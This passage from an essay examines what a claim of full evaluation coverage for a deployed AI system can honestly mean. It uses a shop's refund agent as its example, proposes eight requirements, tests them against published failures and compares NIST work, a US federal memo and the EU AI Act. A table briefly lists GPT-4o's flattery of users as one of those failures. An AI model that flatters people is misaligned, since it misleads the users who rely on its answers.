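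The third premise is easier to dispute, because it is reasonable to think that an agent that has handled 1,000 refund requests correctly will almost certainly handle the next one. But that is a claim about how often the agent fails. If the 1,000 requests were a random sample, the rule of three still allows about 150 failures a month in the shop's traffic. Ordinary wording can also cause failures, like the extra phrase that made a sentiment model fail far more negation tests, and the agent can even fail on a message it handled correctly yesterday.

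A better objection is that some systems aren't open-ended. Suppose the shop has a model write one sentence for each of 12 return reasons in 4 languages, which makes 48 inputs, few enough for staff to check them all. If they store the 48 approved sentences and show customers only those, the literal claim is nearly true, although the website could still display the wrong sentence. But the shop has then replaced the live model with a table. If the model runs live, its wording can vary between runs or change when the supplier updates the model. Closed sets also grow quickly. Adding the refund amount, in cents up to $1,000, turns 48 inputs into 4.8 million.

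The shop can also rule out particular failures in an open-ended system. If the payment code refuses any refund larger than the original charge to that card, no message can make the agent overpay the card. The shop then only has to verify a few lines of ordinary code, which receive numbers instead of prose. This works for amounts and identity checks, but no such rule can guarantee that Dana understands the agent's explanation.

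### A standard for the bounded claim

A bounded claim is useful only if someone could discover that it is false. Eight requirements would make that possible:

1. **A complete list of AI uses, each with a named owner.** A system that is missing from the list can't lower the percentage. Compiling the list takes some searching, because staff may use AI services that nobody approved. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, report that participants in workshops held by NIST described not knowing who was using which systems, including on personal devices. Owners matter because teams tend to assume that somebody else is watching. *The ML Test Score* (Breck, Cai and colleagues, 2017), a scoring scheme for machine-learning systems at Google, describes several teams that did no monitoring of their own because a larger system used their output and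 its engineers would notice any problem. A small system's errors can disappear in a larger system's noise.

2. **A dated golden set tied to real traffic.** Staff should regularly report what share of live traffic the set represents. Otherwise the set may represent last year's customers, or the staff themselves. One Google team ran a worldwide service with no way to detect poor results confined to a single country, and relied heavily on its own use of the product.

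3. **A validated grader for every failure mode judged serious.** When a grader misses a failure, the failure counts as a pass. The shop should therefore report how many good and bad outputs each LLM judge gets right, and decide which failures are serious before it sees any results. A person can fill the gap while a judge is unfinished. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI committed to blocking launches on proxy measurements or qualitative signals when it couldn't yet measure a behaviour well.

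4. **Runs on every change, on the build that users receive.** Results from another build may not apply. Breck and colleagues found that many teams had suffered production problems because a system processed its data differently in training and in live use, yet this was among the checks that teams ran least. The release gate also needs two limits. If it accepts a fall of up to three points from the previous version, ten releases could take the agent from 90% to 60% without a single block. Breck and colleagues recommend a tight limit against the previous version to catch sudden drops, and a looser fixed limit to catch slow decline.

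5. **Random sampling of live traffic, with a person reading some of it.** The other requirements mostly concern failures that somebody has already thought of. Breck and colleagues warn that offline testing, however extensive, "cannot by itself guarantee" good performance in production, partly because the world changes after the test data is collected.

6. **A deadline for turning incidents into test cases.** Without one, a known failure can wait for months in a support queue while the dashboard shows that every listed failure mode has a case. Participants in the NIST workshops were unsure what the plan was once monitoring had found an anomaly. Five working days would be reasonable for the refund agent, because one case takes an hour or two to write.

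7. **Depth matched to stakes.** The refund agent needs all of this, while a tool that summarises meetings may need only an owner and a person who regularly reads some summaries. The level should depend on what people do with the output. Vought (2025), in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a White House budget office memo to US federal agencies, calls AI "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. A similar test would move the shop's summaries to a higher level once buyers started using them as a record of agreed prices.

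8. **Published exclusions and error bounds.** A reader who knows that the evals include no hotel orders can ask for a manual check of those. Without the exclusions, the same reader would probably assume that hotel orders were included. The error bounds should include the share of planted faults that the evals detect, since that measures the evals themselves.

An auditor could test such a claim against ten recent complaints that turned out to be real failures. For each one, the auditor would check whether the system was on the list, whether the failure mode was listed or excluded, and whether a test case existed by the deadline. If several complaints fell outside both the list and the exclusions, the claim would be false.

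### Would it have caught the known failures?

The failures that companies have published offer a rough test of these requirements.

| Failure | Requirement most likely to catch it | How it could still escape |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | A grader for every serious failure mode | Staff don't consider flattery serious |
| Claude requests sent to the wrong servers | Runs on the build users receive, including each type of server | The evals test a correctly routed request |
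| Claude Code losing its earlier reasoning | A golden set tied to real traffic, with sessions resumed after an hour | Another change hides the bug during testing |
| Claude Code's instruction to write short answers | Runs on every change, with a broad set of evals | The set is too small to detect a 3% drop |
| Claude Code's lower reasoning effort | Published error bounds | Managers accept the loss in return for speed |
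| Waymo's cars passing school buses | A deadline for turning incidents into cases | The new cases represent only some of the violations |
| ChatGPT's goblins | People reading live samples | Each mention looks harmless on its own |
| The Washington Post's podcasts | Published error bounds | Managers release the podcasts anyway |

The table makes the standard look better than it is, because requirements written after studying a set of failures will fit those failures. The real test would be how many of next year's failures the standard catches. The table doesn't include the requirement to list AI uses. Companies rarely publish postmortems about systems they didn't know they had, so public incidents provide little evidence for or against that requirement.

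Anthropic tested external builds of Claude Code, but this was not enough to catch the bug that caused lost reasoning, because a change to how the program displayed the model's thinking suppressed the bug in most sessions. When Anthropic later had its models review the faulty code, Opus 4.7 found the bug once it had access to all the relevant code, while Opus 4.6 did not. Anthropic already knew the code was faulty when it ran this review, but the result suggests that a company should not rely on evals alone.

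New and rare failures would go undetected for a while under any standard. If the agent started making a new mistake in one of every thousand conversations, a shop that sampled 400 a week would wait about three weeks on average for its first example. By then the mistake would have affected about 35 customers.

Evals also cannot stop a manager who has read the results from releasing anyway, as happened at the Post. Publishing the failure rate would have made that launch harder to defend, which may be the most a coverage standard can do.

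### Existing rules and rubrics

Several official rules and one well-known industry rubric already address parts of this standard. Some require evidence that a system works well, while others only require an organisation to follow a process.

#### The ML Test Score

Breck and colleagues' rubric contains 28 tests, with seven each for data, model development, infrastructure and monitoring. A team gets half a point for running a test by hand and sharing the results, and a full point for running it automatically and repeatedly. The final score is the lowest of the four section totals. If the shop scored 6 for data, 5 for model development, 6 for infrastructure and 1 for monitoring, its average would be 4.5 but its final score would be 1. Under the rubric, a score of 1 means the system may have "serious holes in reliability", and a score above 5 is exceptional.

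Using the lowest total is a good idea, because a team can't make up for missing monitoring with more tests of its data. But teams earn points for running tests, whether or not the system passes. Under the rubric, teams should fix whatever fails, yet a system could score 7 while failing an automated quality check every night. The score therefore measures the testing process, even though some of the tests concern quality. One checks whether the model is good enough on every important slice of the data, such as each country. Breck and colleagues give the example of limiting a release to 5% error on a slice and to a change of one percentage point since the last version.

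Another test, similar to planting faults, is to give a small number of users a deliberately worse model and see whether the offline scores predict the effect on them. The shop shouldn't test wrong refund amounts this way, but it could test a slightly wordier explanation.

Breck and colleagues interviewed 36 Google teams and found that no more than 80% of them used any one test in the rubric. The rubric mainly concerns models that a company trains continuously on its own data, so several tests, such as checking that the training settings have been tuned, don't apply to a company that uses a vendor's model.

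#### NIST

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary. The framework calls for a methodology of test, evaluation, verification and validation, according to NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026). That document, a draft that was open for comment until October 2026, describes a four-stage method for designing such assessments, and each organisation adapts the method to its own goals. This could produce excellent evidence of quality, but no organisation is obliged to reach any particular level.

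Rao and colleagues' report on monitoring, which NIST published in March 2026, sets no requirements either. It draws on 87 papers and on three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Participants said that there was no standard for monitoring deployed systems, that reliable reference answers were scarce, and that it was unclear what baseline to compare results with or how large a change should trigger action. A supplier that claims to meet "the standard" for AI monitoring should therefore have to say which standard it means. Practices for testing before release are not much more developed. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says that consistent practices for AI evaluations "are only beginning to emerge".

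#### US federal agencies

Vought's memo, M-25-21, binds federal agencies but not private companies. Most agencies must list their AI uses at least once a year and publish a version of the list. For high-impact uses, they must also test the system before deployment, assess its likely effects, and monitor it afterwards. An agency that can't see inside a supplier's model must still test it, for example by sending it queries and examining the answers. An agency reviewer who took no part in development must look for gaps in the assessment, and a named person must sign to accept the risk.

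Agencies had until April 2026 to document these practices, and must stop any high-impact use that doesn't comply. Small, short pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. That officer can also waive a requirement in writing, for instance if it would seriously obstruct critical operations, but the agency normally has to publish a summary of each waiver and the reasons for it. Private companies could usefully publish the same information about their own exclusions.

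The memo sets no pass mark. Under the memo, pre-deployment testing should reflect expected real-world outcomes, but an agency may support the expected benefit with "specific metrics or qualitative analysis". An agency could carry out every step and still approve a system with a high error rate, as long as someone signed for it. The memo mostly requires a process, although the duty to shut down non-compliant systems gives that process some force.

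#### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring evidence of quality, but only for the systems it classifies as high-risk. The current text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page requires providers, the companies that supply AI systems, to test a high-risk system before release against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance. Those thresholds must suit the system's purpose, and any remaining risk must be acceptable. The text on the Commission's *Article 15* page requires providers to declare in the instructions for use the system's accuracy and the metrics behind it. A customer can then compare the declared figure with the system's actual performance.

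Providers must collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 72* page, this data must let the provider judge whether the system still meets the Act's requirements, including the one on accuracy.

The Act still lets the provider choose the thresholds. A supplier of software that screens job applicants could pick a low threshold, and a regulator would have to argue that it was inappropriate.

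The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment that came into force in July 2026, also delayed these duties. According to the National Law Review, it moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. AI in products such as medical devices has until August 2028. The amended timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* also postpones the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so the monitoring duty will cover few systems before then. The Commission has until 2 September 2027, three months before the first deadline, to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans.

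| | Who must follow it | What it requires | Who sets the pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML Test Score | Nobody | A process, with some tests of quality | The team |
| NIST's frameworks and reports | Nobody | Nothing | The organisation, if it wants one |
| M-25-21 | US federal agencies | A process, and an end to uses that don't comply | The agency |
| EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 | A process and evidence of quality | The provider, subject to regulators |

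A shop's refund agent isn't among the high-risk uses that the National Law Review lists, and M-25-21 doesn't apply to shops. The shop could probably claim full coverage without breaking either set of rules, though a false claim might break others, such as consumer law. None of the four requires an organisation to measure what share of failures its evals would catch, though that is the figure readers of a coverage claim most need.

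### Objections to the standard

Setting a target for coverage may encourage people to write easy tests. A manager who must reach 100% by Friday, for example, might test the agent's greeting before its handling of gift cards. Rao and colleagues report that workshop participants linked this problem to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to become unreliable once people use it to control behaviour. The participants also mentioned the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where data is easy to find.

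The best defence is to report a figure that is hard to raise without improving the evals. Someone outside the team can choose the planted faults, keep them secret until the test, and replace them afterwards. If staff see the 20 faults and write 20 matching cases, detecting all 20 next time will be weak evidence of coverage. An independent reviewer, like the one US agencies must appoint, can also challenge the list of serious failure modes. Such review makes gaming harder but doesn't end it, because the reviewer usually works for the same organisation. One workshop participant asked how anyone could trust internal compliance monitoring when compliance failures are so common.

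A long standard may also be too much for small teams. Participants in the same workshops described the cost of monitoring, the difficulty of hiring experts, and approval procedures that delayed studies by months. One Google team without suitable tools found a gradual release so painful that it vowed never to do another. Three things reduce these burdens. The depth of evaluation can match the stakes, so most of a small company's AI uses may need only an owner and an occasional reading. A first golden set can be small, as Anthropic advises. Teams can also use shared tools. Breck and colleagues calculated that a hypothetical team that used Google's standard machine-learning platform and followed its usual advice would already count as "reasonably tested".

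The standard applies only to organisations that claim full coverage. A three-person team that tests only refunds can say so, and customers will learn more from that than from an unsupported claim of 100% coverage.

The most convincing objection is that the words "full coverage" create false confidence however carefully a company defines them, because the people most likely to be misled don't read the definitions. An executive may see the label on a dashboard and never open the page of exclusions. Managers may then cut the human reviews that were catching what the evals missed.

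The objection is a good reason to give up the label, but not the eight requirements. The shop can replace the percentage on its dashboard with a short statement that puts the failures and exclusions next to the successes, and give it an expiry date so that nobody relies on old results. For the refund agent, it might read:

> **Refund agent, version 31. Owner: refunds manager. 1 December.**
>
> Our evals check for 14 serious failure modes, using 200 cases that we compared with live traffic in November. They run on every change and weekly on the live system. An outsider planted 20 faults, and the evals caught 16 (95% interval: 58–92%). Our clarity judge misses about one unclear explanation in five. The manager read 400 random conversations from November and found eight failures (2%; interval: 1.0–3.9%). We turn confirmed incidents into test cases within five working days. We don't test hotel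 orders, payments split three ways, or languages other than English and Spanish. The evals may also miss new and rare failures. This statement expires on 1 March, or sooner if the model changes.
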